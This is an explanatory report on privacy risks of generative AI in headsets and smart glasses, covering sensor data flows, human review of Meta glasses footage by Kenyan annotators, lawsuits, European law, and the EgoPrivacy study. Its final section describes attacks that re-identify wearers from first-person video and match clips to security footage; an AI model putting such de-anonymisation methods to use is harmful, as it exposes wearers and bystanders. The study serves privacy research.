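# Privacy and trustworthiness of generative AI in headsets and smart glasses

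## What headsets and AI glasses sense, and where the data goes

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, in which computer-made content replaces or overlays what a person sees and hears. A virtual reality (VR) headset covers the eyes and shows an artificial scene. Augmented reality (AR) puts labels, arrows or objects over the real surroundings, and mixed reality (MR) lets the user handle those objects as if they were in the room. *When Generative AI Meets Extended Reality* (Zhu, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a trainee firefighter who pulls the pin on a virtual extinguisher and puts out a virtual fire in a real room. AI glasses are spectacles with a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. Some also have a display. On those that don't, the only computer-made content is sound, usually a voice that answers questions.

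Generative AI means models that produce text, speech, images or 3D objects in response to a request. The most relevant kind here is the vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Glasses that use such a model can answer questions about whatever the wearer is looking at. Only the wearer gets the answer, but the camera and microphones also pick up bystanders, people nearby who are not using the device.

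### Products on sale in late 2026

Glasses are the fast-growing part of this market. Shipments of AI glasses in the first half of 2026 were 263% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Models without a display made up 96% of these shipments, and Meta had 94% of that segment. Meta's display-less glasses were therefore about nine in ten of all AI glasses shipped, so its design decisions matter more than any other company's.

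Meta sells the Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses, whose assistant, Meta AI, describes surroundings and reads text aloud. Since September 2025 it has also sold the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the right lens. Samsung's first glasses go on sale on 10 December in the United States and South Korea, from $395, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026). They weigh 41 grams, have no display, and run Google's assistant Gemini on Android XR, Google's operating system for glasses and headsets. The wearer can ask about a landmark, have a sign translated, or get spoken directions. Dezeen's *Google and Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear frames by Gentle Monster* reports that a version with a display is due later. Snap and Xreal are also in the market. Apple has not announced any glasses, but O'Boyle (2026), in *Supplier claims it's been working on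 "Apple's AI glasses"*, reports that a supplier says it has worked on a pair.

The main headsets are Meta's Quest 3, Apple's Vision Pro and Samsung's Galaxy XR, which came out in 2025. Headsets matter here because they carry many more sensors than glasses do, although Samsung does not expect them to become a "mass scale business", according to eWeek's *Samsung Reveals ‘Galaxy Glasses’*.

### The sensors

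Every device in this group has at least one outward-facing camera. On AI glasses, it is a colour camera at the front of the frame, with 12 megapixels on both Samsung's glasses and the Meta Ray-Ban Display. It takes the wearer's photos and videos as well as the pictures sent to the assistant. Headsets have several more cameras. Some track walls and furniture from frame to frame to calculate the headset's position, and others provide a live picture of the room on the inner screens, because a closed headset blocks the wearer's view. These cameras capture first-person video, which is footage from roughly the height and direction of the wearer's eyes. It mostly shows other people, screens, letters and the insides of homes, and little of the wearer except their hands and an occasional reflection in a mirror.

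A depth sensor measures how far away each surface is, usually by timing reflected infrared light or by projecting a pattern of dots and measuring how it distorts. Headsets combine these distances with camera images to build a spatial map, a 3D model of the surfaces and objects around the device. They use the map to place a virtual cup on a real table, for example, or to warn the wearer about a wall. The map affects the privacy of everyone who lives or works in the room, including people who were out when the wearer made it. Most glasses without a display have no depth sensor because they don't show virtual objects.

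Samsung fits four microphones, and Meta fits five or six, depending on the model. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software uses the differences to separate the wearer's voice from the noise around it. The microphones pick up requests to the assistant, phone calls and the soundtrack of videos. They can also pick up people outside the camera's view, such as a colleague standing behind the wearer. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 95 papers on XR systems that use large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, notes that the tone of a spoken request can reveal the speaker's emotion.

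Accelerometers and gyroscopes register how the head moves and tilts many times a second, so that the picture can turn with it. Zhu and colleagues put the tolerable delay between movement and image at 20 milliseconds. Hand controllers contain their own motion sensors, and headset cameras can follow bare hands. The wristband that comes with the Meta Ray-Ban Display reads electrical signals from the muscles and converts them into commands. All this motion data concerns the wearer, and people move differently enough that a record of positions and angles can identify them.

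Inside many headsets, small infrared cameras track the eyes and, on some models, the lower face. Eye tracking lets the wearer select a button by looking at it. It also saves computing power, because the headset can draw in full detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at. Eye and facial movements also animate the wearer's avatar, the figure that represents them in a virtual meeting. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that adjust their content to the user's attention. Gaze is the hardest item on the list for the wearer to withhold. A person can stay silent or choose not to wear the headset, but has little control over where their eyes go in the first half-second of looking at something.

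Headsets and glasses get their location from satellite positioning, often through the paired phone. Navigation and questions about what is nearby depend on it. Location data mainly concerns the wearer, but when it is attached to a photograph of a stranger, it also records where that person was and when.

Most of these readings do not reach the generative model. Generative AI in XR has so far mainly used the camera and the microphone. Among the research systems that Zhang and colleagues tabulate by input, seventeen use speech, fifteen use camera images, eight use gaze and four use motion sensors.

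### One request, from the kitchen to the server and back

Zhu and colleagues illustrate AR assistance with the example of someone who opens the fridge and asks aloud what they can cook with the food in it. Suppose that person is wearing AI glasses.

The glasses have to analyse sound all the time to catch a wake word such as "Hey Meta". A small detector on the device typically compares the last moments of audio with the wake phrase and discards them if they do not match. The microphone is therefore always on, but recording in the ordinary sense starts when the detector hears the wake phrase or mistakes another sound for it.

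After the wake word, the glasses record the question and, because it refers to something visible, take a picture of whatever is in front of the wearer. At the fridge, that would include eggs and half a cabbage, but perhaps also a box of insulin in the door, a school timetable under a magnet and a flatmate reaching for the milk. These details are sent with the rest of the picture, even though the wearer did not ask about them.

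A 41-gram frame has little room for a battery or cooling, so the phone takes over much of the work. It may turn speech into text or shrink an image before sending it on. Computation on the glasses, headset or paired phone instead of a company's servers is called on-device processing. It is the best protection available at this stage, because nobody else can keep a picture that never leaves the phone. Outsiders often find it hard to establish how much processing happens on the device. eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* pointed out in July 2026 that Google had not documented how Android XR divides processing among the glasses, the phone and the cloud.

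The same uncertainty affects a safeguard on Samsung's glasses. Gizchina reports that the system blurs bystanders' faces when the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, but says it would want to see how well this works in busy places before trusting it. Where the blurring happens matters as much as how well it works. Blurring on the phone would keep the flatmate's face from the company, while blurring on the server would hide it only from whatever handles the image afterwards.

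The query that reaches the server usually includes a system prompt along with the wearer's question and a picture. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that developers add and the wearer does not see. The assistant may also draw on the wearer's account. Google (2026) says in the October version of its Gemini Apps privacy notice that it collects information from connected services, such as search and YouTube history, and information about the apps on the user's device.

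On the server, a vision-language model converts the picture and the words into numbers that it can process together, then generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Some systems use several models in sequence, such as one for the image and another for the speech. Software then reads the reply aloud or, on a device with a display, places the cooking steps in the wearer's view. This basic process does not check the reply against what is in the fridge. If the recipe calls for a cheese that is not there, the wearer hears about it in the same fluent voice as about the eggs. Output stated as fact but with no basis in the input or the world is called a hallucination. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the generative model's output with a narrower model that only recognises objects.

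The round trip also takes time. Zhu and colleagues cite an average of 10.35 seconds from speech to action for LLMER, a research system that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That figure is dated, but it is far above the 20 milliseconds allowed for head movement, which is why tracking has to run on the headset. A request for a recipe can wait for a response from a data centre, where the heaviest models run anyway.

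The company's terms determine what is kept after the wearer closes the fridge. Storage, human review and training are separate decisions, so a promise about one doesn't cover the others. In the May version of the same notice, Google (2026) lists the audio, video and screens that users share with Gemini Live, its mode for spoken conversation. The October version also lists the content that Gemini generates and the model's "thinking steps". A stored record can therefore include a written account of the fridge as well as the picture, and text is much easier to search. According to Gizchina, Samsung says that the images Gemini receives from its glasses will not be used to train its AI or target advertising. This restricts how the images are used, but a company could honour it and still keep them for months. People may also view stored footage to check or label it, a practice at the centre of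 a dispute over Meta's glasses.

### Assistants that wait for a question, and assistants that do not

The kitchen request is an example of what Zhang and colleagues call reactive triggering, in which the system calls the model only after the user does something. Under proactive triggering, software calls the model in the background, at intervals or whenever a new object comes into view, and offers help that nobody requested. For example, a proactive assistant might mention that the pan is smoking. Zhang and colleagues classify seventeen research systems as reactive and seven as proactive, and they give Meta AI on the Quest and the Ray-Ban glasses as commercial examples of the reactive kind.

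Products no longer divide neatly into those that sense on request and those that sense continuously. In a live session such as Gemini Live, the user starts the conversation once and can then share video and sound for as long as it lasts. Google aims to go further, with glasses that "see and hear what you do" and remember what is important to the wearer, according to its *A new look at how Android XR will bring Gemini to glasses*. To do this, the glasses have to take in a lot of information before anyone knows which parts will be important.

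A reactive assistant takes a picture when the wearer chooses, often after a spoken question that bystanders can hear. A proactive assistant takes pictures on a schedule set by software, so bystanders hear no question beforehand. Continuous operation can also mislead the wearer. A wearer who has come to expect warnings may take the absence of one as a sign that a pan on the stove is fine, when the model may have missed the smoke.

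### What generative models add to older XR

XR used cameras, spatial maps and voice commands before generative AI. Toolkits such as Google's ARCore and Apple's ARKit could detect surfaces and measure depth, but Zhu and colleagues explain that developers still had to place labels and arrows largely by hand. Programs could also recognize only the kinds of objects they had been trained to find, such as bottles.

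People can ask a vision-language model open-ended questions about an image. They can use the same photo of a fridge to get a recipe, a guess at the household's income or an answer to whether someone there has diabetes, without writing new software for each task. Inference attacks, which use data collected for another purpose to work out facts a person never disclosed, therefore take much less effort. This also changes the value of old footage, because whoever holds it can now ask a model about it in plain language.

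The other change is in the output. Users know that a dragon in a VR game isn't real. But "That is parsley", spoken in the ear or shown as a label above a plant, is a claim about the world, and the wearer has little reason to take it as anything else. Zhu and colleagues mention two typical errors: a virtual cup that hangs in mid-air and a wrong label on a real object. The wrong label is harder to notice because, unlike the floating cup, it doesn't look wrong.

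Research on generative AI in extended reality (XR) has mostly focused on making things inside virtual scenes rather than on the voice-controlled camera glasses that people buy. In *When Generative Artificial Intelligence meets Extended Reality*, Ning, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published from 2023 to early 2025 and kept 26 of 673 candidates. Design was the largest field of application, at 43%, followed by education and training at 17%. One of their examples turns a hand-drawn sketch and a spoken description into a 3D model. They conclude that generative AI in XR mainly produces one type of output from a snapshot of the user's input, and that studies often neglect the principles of human-computer interaction. They name security and privacy, user autonomy and child protection as areas that still need exploring. The sample is small, and the search ended in April 2025, before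 most of the growth in glasses.

### Privacy, trust and trustworthiness

Privacy is about who learns what about whom. In the kitchen, a company may learn about the insulin, and data about the flatmate may end up on a server without the flatmate agreeing. Zhu and colleagues warn in particular about shared settings such as classrooms and healthcare, where faces or patient records may stream to a model without anyone's explicit awareness or consent.

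Trustworthiness is a separate problem from privacy. It concerns whether people have good reason to rely on a system's output. That depends on accuracy and reliability, but also on intent, since a correct answer can still serve someone other than the wearer. Trust, by contrast, is the wearer's attitude, and it can be higher or lower than the system deserves. Overreliance means acting on wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Underreliance can also be harmful, for instance when a wearer ignores a correct warning about an allergen.

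In the trade press, "trust" often means confidence in how a company handles data. Tom's Guide's *Inside Google's plan to win over your face with AI glasses* examines whether Google can make smart glasses that the public trusts, and compares this with Meta's record on privacy. This kind of trust is separate from trust in the AI's accuracy, since glasses from a company people trust with their data could still misread a medicine label.

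A small model that runs entirely on the phone keeps a picture of the fridge private but may misidentify half of the contents. A large model on a server may identify every item correctly, but a copy of the picture may stay on the server. Some privacy safeguards also make the answers worse. Blurring faces protects bystanders, but a blind wearer who asks whether the person across the table is smiling will get a worse answer, or none.

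## Human reviewers and the footage from Meta's AI glasses

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were viewing intimate footage from Meta's AI glasses. The workers were annotators, who view and label data used to train AI models. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* explains that they worked for Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing firm that labelled data for Meta. The reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. Meta accepts that contractors look at some of what wearers share with its assistant. The dispute is over whether wearers and bystanders knew, and whether Meta's safeguards worked.

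### What the annotators described

Most annotation is routine. Workers draw boxes around objects, such as plants or vehicles, and label images, video and speech, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. Annotators also read transcripts of conversations with Meta AI and judged whether it answered correctly.

The workers told the newspapers they also saw people walking naked out of bathrooms, changing clothes and having sex. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* adds bank cards and wearers watching pornography. The transcripts included conversations about crimes, protests and sex. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said. Business Standard (2026) quotes another who thought the wearers had no idea, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

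These claims rest on testimony from workers who had little chance to bring out proof, because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and Sama banned personal phones in its offices. But several workers gave similar accounts, and former Meta employees in the United States confirmed some of the technical details. The accounts don't establish how common such clips were, and would fit either a few dozen a year or a few dozen a shift.

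Working conditions also affect privacy. The workers said that anyone who asked questions risked losing their job, and PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) reports that some felt unable to refuse assignments. An annotator who sees a naked stranger on the screen is well placed to notice that a filter has failed, but few would report it under those conditions.

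### How the clips reached Nairobi

Wearers can press a button to take a photo or video for themselves, or ask Meta AI about something in view. The published explanations of how clips reached the annotators mainly involve the questions wearers ask Meta AI.

UploadVR traces part of the problem to an update that let the assistant respond to ordinary questions about the surroundings. "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" is now enough to make the glasses take a picture. The update made the assistant easier to use, but it also made false detections of the wake word more serious. If the assistant then mistakes what it hears for a question about the scene, the glasses can send a picture that nobody asked for. In the United States and Canada, wearers can also use Live AI, Meta's counterpart to Gemini Live, which can send video.

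Accidental activation is a better explanation for stray pictures than for videos of people having sex. Those videos might have come from Live AI sessions, or from wearers who recorded on purpose and then shared the footage with the assistant. The workers saw the clips but may not have known how they were made. It is also unclear which countries the clips came from, and whether European law applies depends on that.

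Some wearers may not have known that the camera was involved, because asking a question aloud feels like using a microphone. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna privacy organisation None Of Your Business (NOYB), told the newspapers that people may not realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant.

News reports describe different aspects of consent. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder reports that wearers cannot turn off the processing of speech, text and images that the assistant needs to work. These reports can both be true because answering a question and training a model are separate uses. But Meta's later statement to Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, did not mention an opt-in: "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data."

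### Why face blurring did not always work

According to the former Meta employees, software automatically blurs faces before annotators see the data. Such software usually uses a detector to mark regions that look like faces and a second program to blur them. If the detector misses a face, it stays unblurred.

One of the former employees said the blurring algorithms "sometimes miss," especially in difficult lighting. Glasses produce many difficult images because the wearer's head moves, rooms are dim in the evening, and people nearby are often half out of the frame. The assistant is likely to struggle with these images too, which makes them useful for training. A company that sends its hardest images to human reviewers may therefore be sending the ones that are blurred least reliably.

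Even a low error rate matters at this scale. ChannelNews puts Meta's sales at around 7 million pairs in 2025. For illustration, if reviewers received a million faces a year, a detector that caught 99% of them would miss 10,000. Meta told Hong that it takes "steps to filter this data to help remove identifying information", but the statement doesn't include an error rate.

Even perfect face blurring would leave much of what the workers described visible, including naked bodies and bank card numbers. A friend might also recognise someone by a tattoo or a bedroom.

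### What Meta keeps and what the wearer can switch off

Meta has different rules for different kinds of data. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that Meta says it does not use the content of users' photos and videos to train its AI, an assurance that appears alongside the settings for the wearer's own photo gallery. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*, Meta told the BBC that contractors may examine some images and videos that people share with Meta AI, to improve how the system understands them.

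Meta has a separate notice for voice, the *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which counts what people say when they use a wake word as a voice interaction. The Decoder described a 2025 change under which Meta stores such recordings by default and trained reviewers help improve its speech technology. Meta also separates "Essential Data", which it uses automatically to keep the devices working and secure, from "Additional Data", which it uses for product development and personalisation if the wearer agrees.

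| Data | How long Meta keeps it | Review and training | Wearer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos in the wearer's gallery | 30 days on Meta's servers if cloud media is on (Engadget) | Meta says it does not train on them | Cloud media is optional; deleting an item in the app also deletes the cloud copy |
| Images and video shared with Meta AI | No fixed period in Meta's answers to the press | Contractors may review them | The wearer can avoid asking visual questions, but cannot turn off processing and keep the assistant |
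| Voice requests and transcripts | Up to one year (The Decoder) | Trained reviewers help improve speech technology | Deletion in the app at any time |
| Accidental voice activations | Up to 90 days (The Decoder) | Meta saves them before deletion | Automatic deletion |
| Additional Data about the device | As long as Meta needs it | Product development and personalisation | The wearer chooses whether to allow it |

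The last retention rule comes from Meta's disclosure on the data its glasses generate about themselves and their environment. Meta keeps this data for as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests, and gives wearers no date by which it will be deleted.

The rules also vary by country. The UK version of Meta's (2026) supplemental privacy policy took effect on 12 October, while the version for Iceland dates from 5 March. Regional differences may explain why The Decoder first reported that voice recordings are stored by default and later, in its report on the Sama case, that storing them requires active consent.

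Meta therefore promises not to train on a birthday video that the user never shares with the assistant, but it makes no such promise about what the user shares when asking Meta AI about the cake. Turning off cloud media does not change this, because that setting covers the gallery. Deleting a file prevents future uses of it but does not remove its influence from a model that Meta has already trained on it. Sardeli likewise said that the user "in practice loses control" once the material has gone into a model.

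### The end of the Sama contract

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the report, according to the BBC as cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). This affected who might see the footage more than whether anyone would see it. In its September statement, Meta still reserved the right to review what people share with Meta AI, and said this "works the same way as many other companies".

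Sama had lost work from Meta before, when it stopped moderating content for the company in 2023 after reports of traumatised workers and alleged union-busting. It then moved into labelling images. In 2021, its workers had labelled text about sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, for roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. When a client ends a contract like this, the workers bear much of the harm, including those who spoke out. The next contractor's staff may conclude that speaking to reporters can lose them the contract.

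### The lawsuits

Wearers sued Meta in federal court in California in March. They argue that its marketing, including the slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you", hid from buyers that Meta sent recordings to contractors who could view and label them. Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and "will fight them".

On 31 August the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that also covers people who never bought or wore the glasses. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to the recording cannot have agreed to Meta storing it, using it to train AI and showing it to workers overseas. This is a stronger argument than a complaint about filming in public, because a bystander can see the camera but cannot tell from the frame whether a picture or video will stay on the phone or go to an annotator.

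It is also harder to establish who belongs to a group of bystanders than to a group of buyers. A buyer can point to a purchase and to advertising that influenced it, but most bystanders will never find out whether a clip of them reached Meta. However, bystanders never accepted Meta's terms, so Meta can't easily use those terms to show that they consented.

Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes the plaintiffs as dozens of consumers. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 70 users say Meta exposed intimate or sensitive footage of them to reviewers abroad. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping claims with product-defect claims. The two theories lead to different remedies.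 Wiretap law concerns whether people consented to the interception of a conversation, whereas a defect claim faults the design of the glasses, so a clearer privacy notice might not be enough to answer it.

The main case is now a consolidated suit with a proposed class of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but only if the court approves the class. Hong noted in September that the plaintiffs had not proved their allegations in court, and there has been no sign of a ruling since.

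### Recordings that nobody requested

In October 2026, some owners wrote in online forums that their glasses had recorded conversations without their consent after an update to the device's built-in software. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, reports that Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. Meta's answer suggests that there was an error, but forum posts are weak evidence of how many people it affected.

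One user has since filed a proposed class action in California, claiming that the glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. The case is separate from the dispute over Sama, but it weakens one of Meta's main defences. Meta says it may review what people share with Meta AI, and that defence depends on people having meant to share it.

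### The senators' letter

Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts raised the covert filming of strangers and the review of footage in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 29 October. They wrote that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before launching its first glasses in 2021 and had gone ahead anyway.

The senators asked what safeguards Meta has against the capture and processing of intimate images without consent, and whether it had assessed the glasses' potential for voyeurism. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reports that they also asked which images Meta uses for training and whether people can have their data deleted. They cited Meta's disclosures that it may keep images from its visual AI features and use them to train AI, with help from human reviewers.

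The senators accept human review when it fulfils a service that the person in the picture knowingly requested. They object to "exposing unsuspecting individuals' intimate moments to strangers for AI training". Their rule would make human review hard to justify for almost any image with a bystander in it. For example, if a wearer photographs a flatmate and asks what the flatmate is cooking, the person in the picture did not request the service.

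Meta had until 25 November to answer the two senators' letter, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks from AI* (Mangalam, 2026). As of early December there was no sign of a public reply. The letter doesn't compel Meta to respond, but lawyers in the civil cases could use any written reply.

### What European law requires

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta asking for answers, according to Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers*. In Sweden, Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the data protection authority IMY, explained the law to the newspapers. Both were early steps, well short of a finding against Meta. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead regulator in the EU because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin.

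The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not ban companies from sending footage to reviewers abroad, but they first need a legal basis for processing it, such as consent, and must provide clear information about the processing. Data about a person's health or sex life needs a further justification, often explicit consent. Sardeli said that if this review happens in Europe, both transparency and a legal basis are missing. Nobody has publicly established how much of the footage came from European wearers, so it is unclear how far her criticism applies.

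A second set of rules covers transfers of data out of the EU. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Kenya did not have one at the time of the Sama report, and talks with the EU had begun only in May 2024. Without one, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which bind the recipient to European standards. They must also check whether law and practice in the destination country would undermine those clauses. Wierup said that if Meta is the controller (the company that decides why and how to process the data), at least the same protection must apply when its subcontractors handle the data.

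Keeping the files on a European server would not avoid these rules. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case about staff in China who had remote access to European users' data. An annotator in Nairobi who opens a clip from Dublin is in a similar position. Contractual clauses are not always enough either. Meta used them to send Facebook data to the United States, and the same regulator fined it €1.2 billion in 2023.

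Meta says in its privacy policy that it transfers data because it "operates globally". That is a business reason, but the legal question is whether the contract with each recipient and the conditions in that recipient's offices give Europeans the protection they would have at home.

### Why models need labelled footage, and where else to get it

Much of a vision-language model's training data comes from the internet, where people have usually framed and lit their pictures with some care. Pictures from glasses are tilted, blurred and full of things the wearer did not mean to show. Labels let developers correct the model's mistakes on such images and measure whether a new version makes fewer. Transcript review serves a similar purpose. If a wearer asks about a plant and hears the wrong name, someone or something has to recognise the error before developers can fix it.

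AI now does part of this work. For SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, one set of models proposed the outlines, and human and AI annotators checked and corrected them. This reduces the number of images that people have to see, but people are still needed because a model that checks another model may miss the same errors.

**Opt-in collection** is the most obvious reform. Apple introduced it for its assistant Siri in 2019. After reports that contractors were hearing private recordings, it suspended the programme, made participation optional and limited the listening to its own employees. An opt-in gives wearers a real choice, but the sample is smaller and less varied. It does not solve the problem the Sama workers described, because a wearer may agree to share questions about plants and then send a bedroom scene by accident. If Fortune was right that the wearers had opted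 in, their consent did not prevent this. A wearer's consent also does not cover other people in the room.

**Paid recording** deals with accidents better. Ego4D, a research project led by Meta and a group of universities, collected more than 3,600 hours of first-person video from over 900 people who had agreed to wear cameras. Participants know when they are recording, can ask the people around them for permission, and can check a clip before handing it over. But people behave differently when they know someone will watch, so paid footage contains plenty of cooking and few of the odd, urgent questions that ordinary wearers ask. It also costs money to collect, unlike wearers' queries.

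**Filtering before review** keeps the real queries but removes the most sensitive images. Blurring is a weak form of filtering, because any face it misses stays visible. A stricter filter would discard the whole image whenever a model detected nudity, a bathroom or a bank card. Developers can let it discard many harmless images too, since losing one training image matters very little. As with blurring, filtering on the phone would be safer than on the server. Meta could also publish how often its filter misses sensitive images, measured on test images made for the purpose, so that outsiders could judge the safeguard without seeing anyone's private footage.

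A provider can process a request without being able to read it. In theory, a server can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this is still far too slow for large vision-language models. The practical alternative is a server whose chips prevent even the company's own staff from reading its memory. The phone checks that the server is running approved software, then sends it a picture encrypted for that server. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Meta announced one in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, so it knows how to build the technology.

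Sealed processing leaves nothing for annotators to label. A company that used it for every request would need another source of training footage, most plausibly paid recording. A small opt-in programme with a strict filter could cover the cases that paid recording misses. The assistant might improve more slowly on unusual scenes, and the wearers who depend on it most, such as blind people, would notice first. In September, Meta introduced a simpler option for some customers, audio-only glasses that cannot send pictures to anyone but still have microphones.

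### Google's and Apple's rules

Meta is right that other companies use human reviewers. Google has told Gemini users for years that people, some employed by outside firms, review a sample of conversations. Under its 2025 terms, Google could keep reviewed conversations for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even after the user deleted their activity. The setting that let Google use Gemini Live recordings to improve its services was off by default.

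Samsung has promised that images from its new glasses will not train AI. This is stricter than those general Gemini terms, but it still allows human review to investigate abuse or faults. Buyers would need to know whether Samsung's promise or the Gemini terms apply when a wearer starts a live video session, and whether the promise also covers Google.

Apple makes the strongest promise of the three. It says Private Cloud Compute uses data only to answer the request, does not keep it, and gives Apple's staff no access to it. Apple also lets outside researchers inspect the software, so people don't have to rely only on Apple's word. But Apple has no AI glasses on sale, and its rules cover a phone that people usually have to take out and point at something. When a user sends an image to another company's service, such as ChatGPT, Apple's rules no longer cover what happens to it.

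## What first-person video reveals about the person wearing the camera

The camera on smart glasses points away from the wearer and almost never films their face, which seems to give them some privacy. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this protects wearers by having AI models try to work out their gender, race, age and identity from first-person video, as well as where and when they were filming. Trained models were very good at finding other clips by the same person, but on age they did hardly better than a program that gives everyone the same answer.

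### How the wearer gets into the picture

Hands are the most obvious clue about the wearer. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that hands and the objects they hold often fill the centre of the frame. Footage of them can show skin, sleeves, rings and signs of age. When Li and colleagues examined which parts of the image influenced one model's answers, the wearer's hands stood out.

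The surroundings link clips to each other and to a place. If the same kitchen tiles appear in clips from different days, the clips probably come from the same household. Outdoors, shop signs and building styles narrow down the location.

First-person video can also reveal habits the wearer would rather hide. For *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and then mark everything in their own videos that they would want to hide. One marked their shaking legs and another marked their hands while cracking their knuckles, which they saw as bad habits. Camera movement can also identify the wearer, as headset motion data can.

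Other cameras can capture the wearer's face, which is missing from the first-person video. Someone who films their lunch in a café probably also appears on the café's security camera. An attacker who has both recordings can match them because they show the same room at the same time.

### The EgoPrivacy test

Li and colleagues took first-person clips by known wearers, and footage of those wearers from outside, from two existing collections. Ego-Exo4D supplied 5,625 clips of people in 13 cities doing skilled activities, each filmed by a wearable camera and about four other cameras. Charades-Ego supplied 4,000 clips of everyday activities that 112 people recorded at home. The paper gives the number of people in the Ego-Exo4D part as 839 in the main text, 819 in a table and 740 in an appendix. The last is the safest figure, since Ego-Exo4D's creators also give 740.

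Many participants had not stated their gender, race or age, so five paid online workers judged each person from the outside footage. The researchers dropped labels with less than 80% confidence. The "correct" answers are therefore strangers' perceptions, sorted into coarse categories (two genders, three races and three age groups).

The test has seven tasks, which cover three kinds of privacy:

- **Demographic privacy:** name the wearer's gender, race and age group.
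- **Individual privacy:** find other first-person clips by the same wearer, and find outside footage that shows the wearer.
- **Situational privacy:** find clips from the same place, and find outside footage of the same moment.

The demographic tasks use classification accuracy, the share of clips that the model labels correctly. This measure can be misleading when one label is common. If 80% of the clips come from young wearers, a program that always answers "young" is 80% accurate without using the video at all.

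The other four tasks are searches. A model turns every clip into a list of numbers and ranks the stored clips by how similar their numbers are to those of the clip in question. The measure is the hit rate at k, or HR@k:

HR@k = searches with at least one correct clip in the first k results ÷ all searches

Suppose an attacker runs four searches, and the first correct clip appears in positions 1, 3, 7 and 2. Only one search has a correct clip at the top, so HR@1 is 25%. Three have one in the first five results, so HR@5 is 75%. HR@5 matters more if the attacker is willing to watch five clips per search.

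Li and colleagues define four levels of attacker. The least equipped uses a public model zero-shot, without training it on examples of the task. At the second level, the attacker trains a model on labelled video. At the third, a retrieval attacker also has a pool of outside footage that may include the wearer. Their example is a student who posts first-person videos and an attacker with access to the school's cameras. At the highest level, the attacker knows that several clips come from the same person, which is obvious if one account posted them all, and can combine the guesses from each clip.

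### What the attacks recovered

The table gives the best model's score on each task, in per cent, before the attacker adds any outside footage. For the searches, the score is HR@1.

| Task | Random guess | Most common answer | Zero-shot | Trained | Trained, on Charades-Ego |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Race | 33.3 | 54.2 | 65.4 | 72.0 | 63.7 |
| Age group | 33.3 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 29.7 |
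| Same wearer, first-person clips | 0.6 | – | 4.9 | 81.3 | 72.5 |
| Same wearer, outside footage | 0.6 | – | 7.3 | 50.3 | 45.3 |
| Same place | – | – | 28.6 | 89.2 | not tested |
| Same moment | 0.1 | – | 2.0 | 15.4 | 12.7 |

The attack failed to infer the wearer's age. Three of the four trained models scored exactly 79.73% on Ego-Exo4D, and all four scored exactly 29.70% on Charades-Ego. Different models rarely get identical scores unless they give nearly everyone the same label, which produces a high score only when most people belong to that age group.

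Without further training, the best models were modestly better at identifying the wearer's gender and race than always guessing the most common answer, by 12 and 11 percentage points respectively. Further training improved the race results on Ego-Exo4D, but the trained models did much worse on Charades-Ego, which was filmed in homes. The largest version of VideoLLaMA2 did better there without further training, with 74% accuracy on gender and 67% on race.

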